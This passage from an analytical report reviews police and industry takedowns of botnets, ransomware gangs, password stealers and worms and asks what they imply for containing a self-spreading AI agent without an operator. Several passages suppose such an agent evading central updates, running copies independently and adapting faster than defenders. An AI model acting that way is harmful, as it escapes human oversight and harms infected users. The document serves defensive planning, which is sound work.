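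According to the U.S. Department of Justice, FBI attachés told authorities in more than 50 countries that hosting companies there had IP addresses compromised by Emotet, hundreds in all. This is firmer evidence of Emotet's spread than the claim in some accounts that its control servers were in more than 90 countries. *The Emotet Botnet Is Down*, an anonymous web page, repeats that claim without giving a source. The figure may originally have been a count of servers, since the Ukrainian statement reports more than 90 servers "in many countries" and the Kyiv Post reports 90 in Europe and the US.

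### Why eight states were enough

Eight countries (nine if Sweden is included, as the Justice Department does) could stop a botnet that used machines in more than fifty because police who were willing to act could reach the three main servers and the people who maintained the infrastructure. The botnet's update system delivered a file from servers in one country to infected computers everywhere, so nobody had to ask permission from each country where those computers were located.

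Team Cymru lists several reasons why police could not seize all the remaining first-tier servers, which were in other countries. In some countries, Emotet's activity was not a crime unless it harmed that country's own citizens. Some hosting companies might have had ties to criminals, so serving them with legal papers could have warned the gang. And the gang could have used any servers police missed to take back control.

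A couple of weeks before the takedown, a contact phoned Team Cymru and asked whether it could persuade large network operators to block traffic to the servers that police were not going to seize. The company combined its own list of control servers with lists from Cryptolaemus, a volunteer group that tracked Emotet, and one other source, then gave the result to the operators. It expected perhaps 65% of those it invited to help, but only one declined, because it would not act without a legal order. Another agreed but could not take part because it had frozen all changes to its network during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

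The blocking worked because each copy of Emotet carried a list of server addresses. A computer that could not reach a blocked server tried the other addresses in turn until it reached a server that police had seized and received the police file. After that it contacted only police servers, so the block was needed only until each computer made this first contact.

Team Cymru tested the controllers from several places around the world and found that the number behaving like Emotet had fallen from over 100 to zero. Feodo Tracker, a public list of botnet controllers, still showed 20 online, down from 98. Krebs on Security could not tell whether police were running those 20. They may well have been, since police needed some controllers online to distribute the file. That could also explain why Team Cymru counted none, because its test checked how a server responded as well as whether it was online.

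An agent without an operator might not offer this shortcut, because its copies might not take updates from a central server. Network operators could still help by blocking traffic to a shared address, if the copies relied on one. Against Emotet, blocking required much less legal authority than a seizure, but it depended on network operators' willingness to act against a plainly criminal target.

### The return in November 2021

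The takedown worked at first. Trend Micro (2021), a security company that had tracked Emotet since 2014, reported no new activity after the January operation, only leftover infections. It also predicted that any senior members still free would look for a partner, possibly TrickBot, buy part of that partner's botnet and start again.

For years Emotet had supplied TrickBot with victims. In November 2021 the roles reversed when TrickBot began installing a program that turned out to be Emotet. TrickBot could help because it had survived both Microsoft's use of trademark law against it in October 2020 and an attack by US Cyber Command at around the same time. Boyarchuk and colleagues note that members of Conti, a ransomware gang, are commonly believed to have pushed for Emotet's return.

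Emotet was rebuilt quickly. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* cites researchers at the Bern University of Applied Sciences who counted eight active control servers on a Monday and 14 by the end of the next day. They also found the new infrastructure better secured than the old.

The new Emotet was soon active at scale, but its size relative to the old one is hard to determine. It had fourteen control servers, compared with about a hundred before the takedown, but the count of fourteen comes from its first two days. Boyarchuk and colleagues, who worked for the software company VMware, recorded nine waves of attacks on its customers between January and June 2022 and collected 47,240 samples. The emails and the infection method changed from wave to wave. Some documents used an older kind of Excel macro and checked whether an analyst was watching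 before they ran. The wave and sample counts come from one company's customers and have no matching figure for 2020, so they show a serious return, but not whether it reached the earlier volume.

Emotet's later fate is also uncertain. The VMware measurements stop in mid-2022. The article called Emotet a continuing danger when it was published in October 2023, but that is poor evidence of its condition in 2026. A quiet period would not show that Emotet was gone, since it had already come back from several.

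### Failure or lasting disruption?

The takedown kept Emotet offline for between nine and ten months. German investigators had spent 29 months on the case, or about three months of work for each month without Emotet. By the British and Dutch counts, it was about two. This comparison slightly understates what the investigation achieved, because investigators also collected evidence about people and money that they could use again. But it also leaves out the harm to everyone Emotet infected while police mapped the botnet.

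Those who call the operation a failure can cite two findings besides Emotet's return. Boyarchuk and colleagues found that other malware distribution services, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, filled the gap for a while, so ransomware gangs could buy access elsewhere. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, noted at the time of the takedown that Emotet had often gone quiet for months by itself. Some of its inactivity in 2021 might therefore have happened without the takedown.

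During the earlier pauses, though, the gang kept its infected machines and could resume whenever it liked. In November 2021 it had to borrow another gang's botnet to restart, which suggests that the police file had cut it off from the old machines. The quiet period also lasted about as long as the nine and a half months in which police had counted 1.6 million infected addresses. If Emotet had carried on at that pace, the takedown spared roughly 1.6 million computers. This estimate is generous, since some addresses will have been duplicates or older infections and some victims will have been infected with IcedID instead, but even a quarter of it would be a large benefit from one operation.

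The claim of lasting disruption is true of the network that police seized but not of the business behind it, which needed only the code, some contacts and a few new servers to start again. Police could seize Emotet's servers because the countries hosting them cooperated, but its leaders were probably in a country that would not act. More cooperation among the eight countries could have made the seizure faster or more complete, but it would probably not have led to the leaders' arrest.

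## LockBit, 2024, and Operation Endgame: criminal services that rebuild

Emotet's leaders stayed free and kept the contacts they needed to start again. Police faced the same problem with LockBit, a ransomware gang whose alleged leader lives in Russia. In February 2024 an international task force seized many of its servers, then tried to discredit it among the criminals who worked with it. The gang was running again within days. In 2025 it fell out of the ten most active ransomware groups by one count, but in early 2026 it was among the largest again.

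### A franchise that runs on trust

LockBit appeared at the end of 2019, and by 2022 criminals were deploying it more than any other ransomware, according to Eurojust (2024). It was ransomware as a service. A core team wrote the program that encrypts files and ran the website, while other criminals, known as affiliates, broke into organisations and used the program on them. The two sides split the ransoms. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports nearly 200 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims.

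Later versions of LockBit also let affiliates copy a victim's files before encrypting them. Affiliates could then demand one payment for the decryption key and another for keeping the files private, as Akamai's *What is LockBit Ransomware?* explains. If the victim refused, the gang published the files on its leak site, a dark web page that anyone could read. A company with good backups didn't need the key, but it might still pay to keep its customers' records private. Estimates of the total paid range from more than $120 million (Akamai) to more than $500 million (SC Media).

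Nobody in the ransomware business can go to court over a broken promise, so affiliates have to trust the core team to share the money, protect their identities and keep police out of the system. Victims need some trust too, because paying makes sense only if the key works and the gang deletes the data it stole. A gang known for keeping its word can therefore charge more and attract better affiliates, but it also has more to lose when someone proves that it lied.

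### Operation Cronos

Preparation for the LockBit takedown took 22 months. Eurojust opened a case in April 2022 at the French authorities' request, and Britain's National Crime Agency led the investigation. Eurojust held five meetings for prosecutors, while Europol organised 27 meetings for investigators and four week-long technical sessions to develop leads.

Investigators covertly gained access to LockBit's main platform, including the control panels that affiliates used, and obtained the source code. They could then compare what LockBit had told its affiliates with what its software did.

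Police announced the operation against LockBit on 20 February 2024. They had taken down 34 servers in eight countries: Australia, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. The gang had Russian leadership, but much of its equipment was in countries whose police would help to seize it. Police also arrested two members, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. Eurojust credits ten countries with the investigation, but Finland, Poland and Ukraine are not among them, so at least 13 countries were involved in some way.

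The task force also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) reports that the task force closed 14,000 "rogue" accounts as well. Japanese police, the National Crime Agency and the FBI developed tools to recover files that LockBit had encrypted, and offered them free on No More Ransom, a public website for victims. Victims who can recover their files this way don't need to pay for a key, but the tools do nothing about files the gang has already copied.

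Police kept LockBit's leak site online and used it to expose affiliates and publish evidence that the gang had broken its promises of anonymity and deletion. When an affiliate pressed the button to delete a victim's data, the software only sent a request to the core team, which decided what to do. Candid.Technology's *LockBit suffers financial sanctions and four arrests as part of Operation Cronos* (2024) reports that, according to the authorities, the team had deleted nothing since 2022. The broken deletion promise was especially damaging because LockBit had deceived its own affiliates, and victims had paid for a deletion that never happened. Police had an interest in publishing whatever hurt LockBit most, but they also had the source code, which makes the claim about deletion more credible than an ordinary accusation.

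### Suspects who cannot be extradited

In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, as the person they believed to be LockBitSupp, the gang's administrator and public voice. All three countries imposed sanctions on him, US prosecutors indicted him, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so these measures were unlikely to bring him to trial soon.

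Sanctions can still reduce a suspect's income. They freeze any property he has in the sanctioning countries and generally forbid people and companies there to pay him. A victim who pays a LockBit ransom may be sending him a share of it, so the victim's lawyers, insurers and bank all have a reason to object. If the victim doesn't pay, the affiliate who carried out the attack earns nothing either, and may prefer to work with a gang that isn't under sanctions. Sanctions are much weaker when victims don't know whom they are paying, so a sanctioned gang has an incentive to change its name or use someone else's software.

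This may be why LockBit had denied working with Evil Corp, a Russian gang that the US sanctioned in 2019. In autumn 2024, Australia, Britain and the US sanctioned a man with strong links to Evil Corp whom the National Crime Agency called a prolific LockBit affiliate. That damaged LockBit's credibility again, and victims learned that a payment to LockBit could reach people under older sanctions.

Public naming takes away the anonymity that a gang's leader depends on and sells to others. His associates learn that police have identified him and may wonder what police know about them. A reward gives them a reason to betray him. It is hard to tell whether naming or the reward worked against Khoroshev. Police were still taunting him that autumn with a message on the seized site that thanked him by name for letting them compromise his platform. But in August 2026 RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page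 from an open ransomware tracker, still listed LockBitSupp in connection with the gang's latest version. Naming is also unfair, because governments punish someone on evidence that no court has tested and that he has little practical chance to contest.

The threat of arrest is more convincing when some suspects are caught. In August 2024, a suspected LockBit developer went on holiday to a place that had an extradition agreement with France, and local authorities arrested him at France's request. British police arrested two people the same month, one over suspected ties to an affiliate and the other for suspected money laundering. Spain's Guardia Civil arrested the suspected owner of a bulletproof hosting service at Madrid airport. Europol announced the four arrests in October, along with the seizure of nine more servers. A warrant can be useful years before anyone carries it out because it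 makes foreign travel risky for the suspect.

Operation Endgame, the campaign against services that enable ransomware attacks, combines the same methods. Its first round in May 2024 led to four arrests, and police put eight fugitives on Europe's Most Wanted list, according to DW's *Europol hits malware network in major cybercrime operation*. A year later the authorities obtained international arrest warrants against 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). By November 2026 the campaign had produced 47 warrants and secured or frozen more than €270 million, according to German investigators cited in Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. The number of warrants gives little indication of how many suspects police have caught.

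### How far LockBit came back

Akamai says that LockBit had its servers and software running again within a few days of the February operation. The gang must have kept backups or equipment that police had not reached. As a technical measure, the seizure delayed the gang only briefly.

The effect on the business was larger. Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* reports that LockBit 3.0, the version that had dominated for years, dropped out of the security company NCC Group's list of the ten most active groups in 2025, and attributes this to sustained police action. The gang's own data also leaked in spring 2025, which likely hurt its reputation, so the operation was probably not the only cause.

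Across all gangs, NCC Group recorded 7,874 ransomware attacks in 2025, 50% more than the year before. Qilin, a rival of LockBit, accounted for 1,022 of them. Affiliates who leave one gang take their skills and stolen passwords to the next. The total might have been even higher without Operation Cronos, and breaking up a dominant gang has some value in itself, but these figures give no sign that most of LockBit's affiliates gave up crime.

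LockBit's recovery is hard to measure because nearly all the counts come from leak sites, where the gang writes the entries and can invent or repeat them. A victim who pays quickly may never appear. In December 2025, more than 110 claims appeared on the site of LockBit 5.0, a new version. LeMagIT's *Ransomware* (2026) checked them and found only 48 that were new. Many of the others came from the leak of LockBit's old data, and some had already appeared under other gangs' names. LeMagIT estimated with high confidence the dates of 18 of the new attacks, which were spread from August to November. LockBit had apparently saved up several months of moderate activity and published it in one month to look like a sudden return.

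LockBit did resume attacks, however. Milan's school catering company confirmed an attack in late November, and LockBit removed three December claims from its site, which suggests that some victims may have paid. By the first quarter of 2026, LockBit was again one of the largest gangs, but it no longer dominated. The security company Check Point counted 163 LockBit victims that quarter, about 8% of the 2,122 for all groups, compared with 338 for Qilin, according to ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report*.

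Its activity since then has been uneven. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) records 26 and 33 claims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week from early August. RansomLook had 336 posts for LockBit 5.0 by 22 August, 18 of them from the previous 30 days. The December claims, Check Point's quarter, the two June weeks and RansomLook's last 30 days add up to about 350, which is more than RansomLook's total even without counting April or May. The trackers evidently count differently, so a difference of a few dozen victims between them means little. The slowdown since June appears in both IntelFusions and RansomLook and is probably real, but June itself followed a quieter period, and LockBit may be saving up claims again.

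### StealC, struck in June and again in November

Police hit the password stealer StealC twice within five months during Endgame, which provides a second test of whether criminal services rebuild. A seller calling himself "Plymouth" began offering StealC in January 2023 for about $300 a month, according to SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn't*. His customers infected computers and sold or used what they stole. Some also used StealC to install other malware. In one case described in Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026), researchers imitating an infected machine received a small loader, which then downloaded LockBit ransomware.

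The 326 servers and 142 domains that police took down in June belonged to three malware services. Proofpoint, a security company that took part, attributes 296 servers and 66 domains to StealC and Amadey, which often delivered StealC and shared its infrastructure. The remaining 30 servers and 76 domains add up to 106, the figure Help Net Security gives for the third service, SocGholish. Nobody has published a separate June figure for StealC, so it is impossible to say what share of its old network the operators had restored by November.

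Besides targeting servers in the June action, authorities froze €41 million in cryptocurrency. Microsoft sued alleged operators and affiliates of both products under an American racketeering law, which let its lawyers treat them as one conspiracy. It also cut criminals off from over 18,000 infected computers. Proofpoint and IBM researchers used a flaw they had found in StealC's control panel to help with the disruption. Dutch police recovered more than 24 million logins from at least 384,000 computers, according to Politie's *Operation Endgame*.

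SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen data and takes part in Endgame, found that new StealC infections fell from an average of 389 a day before the June action to 162 a day after it. Infections by rival programs did not fall in the same way, which is decent evidence that the action caused the drop. But StealC was already more than 90% below its January peak before the action, and SpyCloud estimates that the action had prevented only about 900 infections by 5 July. This part of its analysis is fairly persuasive, because a company that supports these operations has little reason to understate their effect.

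The true scale is less certain. Microsoft's figure of 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May is about 10,000 a day, while SpyCloud's figure is a few hundred a day. Microsoft's figure includes Amadey, and SpyCloud counts only infections that sent out stolen data, but those differences may not explain such a wide gap.

The operators then adapted their infrastructure and brought it back online. German police say they found a substantial part of it at Virtualine, a bulletproof host that also used the name Omegatech. In March 2026, Virtualine began selling extra protection against the police. It promised that if it received an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). A formal legal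 request would therefore have given customers who bought this protection an early warning.

The plan offered less protection against police seizing the servers. Dutch police seized dozens of Virtualine's servers in a Limburg data centre, taking hundreds of virtual servers offline and obtaining information on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. The FBI seized the company's main domain, which the US Justice Department announced on 28 October. Virtualine had ignored police for years while running machines inside the Netherlands, so "bulletproof" may say more about how a host responds to police than about where its servers are. Police can deal with a company like this much more easily than with a state that refuses to help.

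German investigators may overstate the result when they describe the hosting provider Virtualine as shut down. Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on another domain and claimed it could rebrand in a day or less. Part of its network stayed reachable, though the security company Silent Push saw signs of serious trouble. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, also described the host as disrupted rather than closed, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026).

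Two days before the announcement about Virtualine, Ahmed (2026) reported in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* that StealC's seller had returned with another product, which reused old code and added remote control of victims' computers.

Police struck again between 9 and 11 November. In all they took 235 servers and 257 domains, as Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports. Nine countries took part: the United States, Canada, Britain, Moldova and five EU members (Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland). The totals again cover three services:

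| Service | What it does | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CastleRAT | Gives attackers remote control of a computer | 120 | 39 |
| StealC | Steals passwords and other data | 102 | None listed |
| Gootloader | Installs other malware, often through hacked websites | 14 | 218 |

The server figures add up to 236, one more than the official total, perhaps because two services shared a machine. StealC's operators had rebuilt a network of about a hundred servers in less than five months. The number of victims they reached with it is unknown because SpyCloud's analysis ends in July.

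Another password stealer, Lumma, recovered faster. Police and companies seized more than 2,300 of its domains in May 2025, and by July it was operating at nearly its earlier level, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*. Its operators said their central server had been wiped remotely but not seized. Emotet, by comparison, did not return for nine to ten months after police cut the gang off from its infected machines.

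Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's federal police, argues that rebuilding gives investigators new leads (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). The StealC case partly supports him, since police found the new network and took it apart within five months. But although police froze cryptocurrency in June, the November action involved no charges and no seizure of cryptocurrency. If the people and most of their money remain out of reach, the operators need only rent more servers, and police may have to repeat the work every few months.

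### Trust, money and fear of arrest

Reputation seems to have mattered more than servers for both LockBit and StealC. LockBit replaced its servers in days but lost its leading position after police showed affiliates that it had deceived them. StealC's steepest decline came in early 2026, around the time researchers exposed flaws in its control panel that could let outsiders and rival criminals see customers' data. SpyCloud thinks this drove some customers away, though it gives at least as much weight to newer products that evaded detection better. The later police operation against StealC had a smaller effect.

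Exposure does not always work, however. Lumma regained customers in early 2026 even though its alleged operators had been publicly identified the year before. Criminals may forgive a supplier's loss of anonymity if the product still makes money, especially when the alternatives are no safer. LockBit's partial recovery suggests that they may also forgive broken promises.

Freezing money hurts people whom police cannot arrest, if they keep it where a company or state can block it. The €41 million frozen in June would have paid for many servers. Warrants work more slowly and depend on someone making a mistake, such as travelling to a country where police can arrest them, but an arrest removes a skilled person who is harder to replace than a machine. All of these methods depend on the target having customers, savings or freedom to lose, which an AI agent may not have.

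Even against human criminals, the benefit of a takedown depends on where the customers go. SpyCloud found that the total supply of stolen passwords did not fall when StealC declined, because buyers moved to other products, especially Vidar. Police would have to damage several suppliers at once, or make criminals distrust the whole market, for the number of victims to fall as much as the number of servers.

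## Botnets with no central server and worms with no operator

Police could hit StealC twice because its operators kept renting servers. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central servers to seize. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, can keep spreading long after its author abandons it. Peer-to-peer botnets and worms are the closest precedents for a self-spreading AI agent. Defenders have become good at cutting infected machines off from whoever controls them, but they are much worse at removing the infections.

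### How a peer-to-peer botnet holds together

Every infected machine stores a list of other infected machines, called its peers. It contacts them at intervals, drops those that no longer respond and adds others, so the network repairs itself as owners clean their computers or switch them off. The operator sends an instruction to a few machines, which pass it on. Many computers sit behind a router or firewall that blocks incoming connections, so the network relies on machines, often called super peers, that anyone on the internet can reach.

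A researcher who has worked out how the malware communicates can imitate an infected machine and join the network. Giving orders is harder because operators often sign their instructions with a secret cryptographic key, and infected machines reject anything without a valid signature. Defenders inside such a network usually can't tell the machines to delete the malware, but they may be able to replace the real peers on each machine's peer list with machines of their own. Once a list contains only the defenders' addresses, all of that machine's requests go to a sinkhole.

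Defenders have isolated botnets in this way for well over a decade. In September 2011 Kaspersky and Microsoft took over Kelihos, a botnet of an estimated 40,000 computers, according to Sophos. Six months later researchers faced a new version that used a slightly different protocol. They planted false entries in the infected machines' peer lists, and these spread until they had replaced every real peer. Kelihos had to be disrupted again in 2017, so isolating one set of machines evidently did not stop its operators from building another.

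Operators can also add a second way of reaching infected machines. GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that defenders disrupted in 2014, could fall back on domain names that the malware generated with a formula. According to CrowdStrike, defenders worked out the formula and sinkholed two long lists of domains, one for Russia's .ru and one for the remaining endings, while a controlled peer list spread through the network. They also had to disrupt the operator's own servers at the same time, or he could have fought back in the first few hours.

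Glassworm, a more recent botnet that targeted software developers, had four separate control channels. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, the operators wrote the addresses of their control servers into transactions on the Solana blockchain and stored settings in BitTorrent's file-sharing network. Nobody, including a registry or hosting company, can delete those public transactions, but defenders can still go after the servers they point to.

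### Sality, 31 August 2026

Sality had no such refinements and still lasted 23 years. It began as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread whenever people copied those files over a network or on a USB drive, so the operator gained new machines without doing anything. Sality's only function was to install other malware. For its last eight years, it mainly installed a program that checked the victim's clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that the program stole at least 12.1 million roubles (about $150,000), enough for one person with almost no running costs. The operator could also put the botnet to other uses at short notice. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality machines flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

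Europol had supported police work against Sality since 2017, as parts of the infrastructure turned up in different countries. In the final weeks, the partners held weekly calls, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), which relays Europol's statement. The United States led the action on 31 August, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took part.

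Sality used digital signatures to protect the software it installed, but it had no control over who joined the network. An infected machine accepted any publicly reachable computer that answered correctly. Every 40 minutes it checked whether its peers were online, raised the standing of those that replied and eventually deleted those that didn't. CrowdStrike used this routine to make the machines discard their real peers, then filled their peer lists with its own. It began with the super peers, which it could reach directly. It couldn't contact machines behind firewalls, so it waited until they contacted one of its sinkholes before emptying their lists.

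The operator could not easily have repaired the weakness, because a new version of Sality would have competed with the old one for the same program files and split the botnet. CrowdStrike says the protocol had not changed in 20 years. Even so, one of its researchers called this the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

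The takedown needed states for a fairly small part of the work. Infected machines also held lists of web addresses from which to download new malware, and a machine that had lost its peers could still have used them. The last lists before the action contained nine addresses, and the four states acted against the domains to close that route. The change to the peer lists reached machines in every other country through the botnet's own protocol, so it didn't require the help of police there. Whether they should have been asked is a separate legal question. The takedown also didn't require help from Russia, where CrowdStrike believes the operator lives.

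Sality was much smaller on the day of the action than Europol's figures suggest. The botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak, and investigators have linked more than 11 million IP addresses to it. The IP address figure, like Emotet's 1.6 million, is a running total rather than a count of machines. CrowdStrike isolated a little over 15,000 machines, so if the peak estimate is right, about 98% of the botnet had disappeared before the action, presumably as people threw old computers away.

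The action stopped the operator from sending anything new to those 15,000 machines, but the malware already on them kept running, and the clipboard program may still be diverting payments. The Shadowserver Foundation had only begun searching for the machines' owners. The September announcements report no arrests and give no count of cleaned machines, and The Record notes that the operator might try to rebuild.

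### Conficker: getting there before the author

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed the patch. Attempted infections on one research institute's monitoring network rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 overnight, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the report, which draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders, who also reviewed the draft. Its praise for their cooperation therefore deserves some caution, but its account of what went wrong is frank.

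Each machine infected with Conficker calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to reach them, so the worm needed no fixed control server. Its author could calculate the same list in advance, register one of the names and leave an update there. Researchers soon worked out the calculation too, but they had to block all 250 names because the author could use any one of them to deliver an update.

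A few months before the effort against the Conficker worm, a single company tried to disable Srizbi, a spam botnet, by registering the domain names its infected machines would contact. The company ran out of money after about two weeks, and the botnet's operators regained control. The effort against Conficker nearly failed too. A small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Then ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names, agreed to waive its fees, and the registries began to block the names themselves. By 12 February 2009, twelve weeks after the worm appeared, the defenders had secured every name it would use for the next ten days.

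The second version of Conficker also used domain names ending in .cn, so the group needed help from China, which has never joined the Budapest Convention. Members expected difficulty and prepared the request carefully, and the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. China then blocked the names more thoroughly than most countries could have. According to some analysts, it also took over names that were already owned without first checking who owned them. It kept the resulting data on its own servers, and sharing that data with the United States became a point of conflict. The request was much smaller than those that usually fail, since it asked China only to block some names in its own registry and involved no prosecution or evidence for a foreign court.

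The worm's author was following the group's work. Four days after the group went public, a variant appeared that could receive updates without a domain name. Another followed within about three weeks. It was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under at least 110 endings, most of them national, and the machines it infected could also pass updates to one another. The group had less than three weeks to organise registries in more than 100 countries, many of which ICANN had never had to contact in an emergency. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Some would not block names without a court order, and a few said that the request would break their own law. But the great majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group had the names blocked.

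The defenders had already failed to register some of the names on 10 and 17 March, and the malware's author used those names to upgrade more machines to the new version. In all, nearly a million computers switched to it. Every machine running the old version tried the whole list, so a single unregistered name could be used to reach all of them. A missed name was slightly less damaging with the new version, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names and so had a 1% chance of trying that one. Across a million machines, about 10,000 a day would still have found it, and they could have passed the update to the others.

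On 7 April the author sent an update through the peer-to-peer channel, which blocking domain names did not prevent. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, apparently for a paying customer, and removed itself on 3 May. The author is not known to have done anything after that. Nearly all the members interviewed thought they had kept him from using the botnet for a major attack. They may be right, but The Rendon Group notes that he did not seem to try very hard, and some members believed that a determined author would have found another gap.

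Some members called the clean-up an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the older versions. Some national registries had stopped blocking domain names for the newest version, partly because of the cost, and the volunteers were worn out. The names had to be blocked for as long as the machines were infected, and nobody had planned how the effort would end. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an undated archive page, reports Conficker on more than 12,000 networks a day and treats it as a sign of very old computers.

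### PlugX: cleaning up after an abandoned worm

Conficker's signatures kept defenders from telling infected machines to remove it, but they had that chance with PlugX, a spying program. Around 2020, a version of PlugX appeared that copied itself to USB drives and from there to other computers. US prosecutors attribute it to a group of hackers paid by the Chinese government. Every copy of this version reported to the same IP address, which its operators had given up by 2023. That September, the French security company Sekoia obtained the address for $7.

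Between 90,000 and 100,000 infected addresses contacted Sekoia each day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months, from some 170 countries. The PlugX worm was still spreading, although it had had no operator for some time. Sekoia also found that it could send the infected machines PlugX's built-in self-delete command.

In April 2024 it offered each state the data on infections in its own territory and let that state decide whether to clean them, rather than sending the command to everyone. States could have the program removed from the computer alone or from any connected USB drive as well. The second option was more intrusive because it meant altering people's files. French prosecutors and police began cleaning machines on 18 July 2024, and Europol helped bring in other countries.

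According to Sekoia, 34 states asked for the data, 22 showed interest in the clean-up and ten carried it out. Those ten are about 6% of the countries with infections. The campaign sent around 59,500 removal commands to roughly 5,500 IP addresses. The number of machines cleaned is uncertain, because all the computers in an office can share one address, and a computer infected again from a USB drive can receive the command twice. American courts separately authorised the FBI to use the same method from August 2024, and by early January 2025 it had removed PlugX from about 4,250 computers in the United States.

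The effort took 16 months from the purchase of the address, and the first machine was cleaned ten months in. Conditions were very favourable, since Sekoia had a working removal command, controlled the only address the worm used and faced no opponent. Most states still did not take part. Some may have lacked a law that allowed it, and others may have seen little reason to act against an old worm. Sekoia's approach respected each state's authority over its own territory but left machines infected wherever a government did nothing.

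### Cutting off the operator and stopping the software

| | Sality | Conficker | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Police work from 2017, action on 31 August 2026 | 12 weeks until the group had every name covered, then daily blocking | 10 months until the first cleaning, 16 until the US operation ended |
| States involved | Four | Registries in more than 100 countries, with little part for police | 34 asked for data and ten authorised cleaning |
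| Result | Operator lost contact with over 15,000 machines | Author mostly kept out, except in March and April 2009 | Program deleted from thousands of machines |
| Infections left | Nearly all at the time of the action | 5 to 13 million after a year | Most of those in states that did not take part |

The response to Conficker shows that very wide cooperation is possible at short notice. The registries were asked to do something easy, within their own borders, against a threat that nobody defended. Cleaning PlugX required each government to decide that it could lawfully alter its citizens' computers, and far fewer did so, even with much more time. Sality needed the fewest states because CrowdStrike could do the main work from inside the network.

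Cutting off an operator prevents new orders and new malware from reaching infected machines. These were most of the danger with Sality and Conficker, since the installed program did fairly little until it received further orders. Cutting off the operator does not prevent the program from spreading, however. In May 2009, with the domain names blocked and the author silent, Conficker was still infecting an estimated 50,000 machines a day.

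Conficker infections clearly lasted months on average before someone removed them. By late 2009 the number of infected machines had levelled off, so removals must have roughly matched new infections. If five to thirteen million machines were infected and 50,000 more joined each day, the average infection lasted between 100 and 260 days. This is a rough estimate because the inputs come from different months, and the true average could lie outside that range. The number of infected machines falls only if people remove copies of a worm faster than it makes them, and blocking domain names had little effect on either rate.

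An AI agent without an operator would start in the position PlugX reached when its operators abandoned it. Isolating its copies from one another could still be worthwhile if they shared stolen passwords, money or improvements to their code and relied on that sharing. Isolation would achieve little if each copy could keep running alone, including on small devices if the necessary models become compact enough.

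The agent might also adapt. PlugX did not change while defenders worked on it, and Sality could hardly change at all. Conficker's author responded to the working group's announcement within four days and multiplied the group's workload by 200 within a few weeks. If an agent could revise its own methods nearly that fast, a clean-up that took ten months to begin would target a version that no longer existed.

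## Acting on machines in a state that has not agreed

The PlugX clean-up went ahead in each country only after its government gave permission. Investigators facing a faster program may not be willing to wait, and sometimes they have nobody to ask, because the host state does not answer or because they cannot tell which state the machine is in. Police, armies and companies have acted without permission in several such cases. Other governments have hardly ever complained in public, but whether the operations were lawful remains unsettled.

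### Policing abroad and breaching sovereignty

The basic rule is that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some other rule permits it. The Permanent Court of International Justice set this out in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, which concerned a collision at sea. The court also said that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Rosenberg (2023), in *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, argues that states now rely on this second statement to act online wherever no treaty clearly stops them.

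The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) sets out how a group of experts think international law applies to cyber operations. For police work, its Rule 11 follows the first passage. The manual is not binding, although advisers from more than fifty states commented on it during drafting.

Under Rule 4, a state's cyber operations must also not violate another state's sovereignty. The experts disagreed about how much an operation has to do before it breaks this rule. According to *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, most of them did not think that installing malicious code on a foreign system and keeping it there was a breach in itself. The chapter argues that unauthorised presence should be enough, because sovereignty includes the right to decide who enters.

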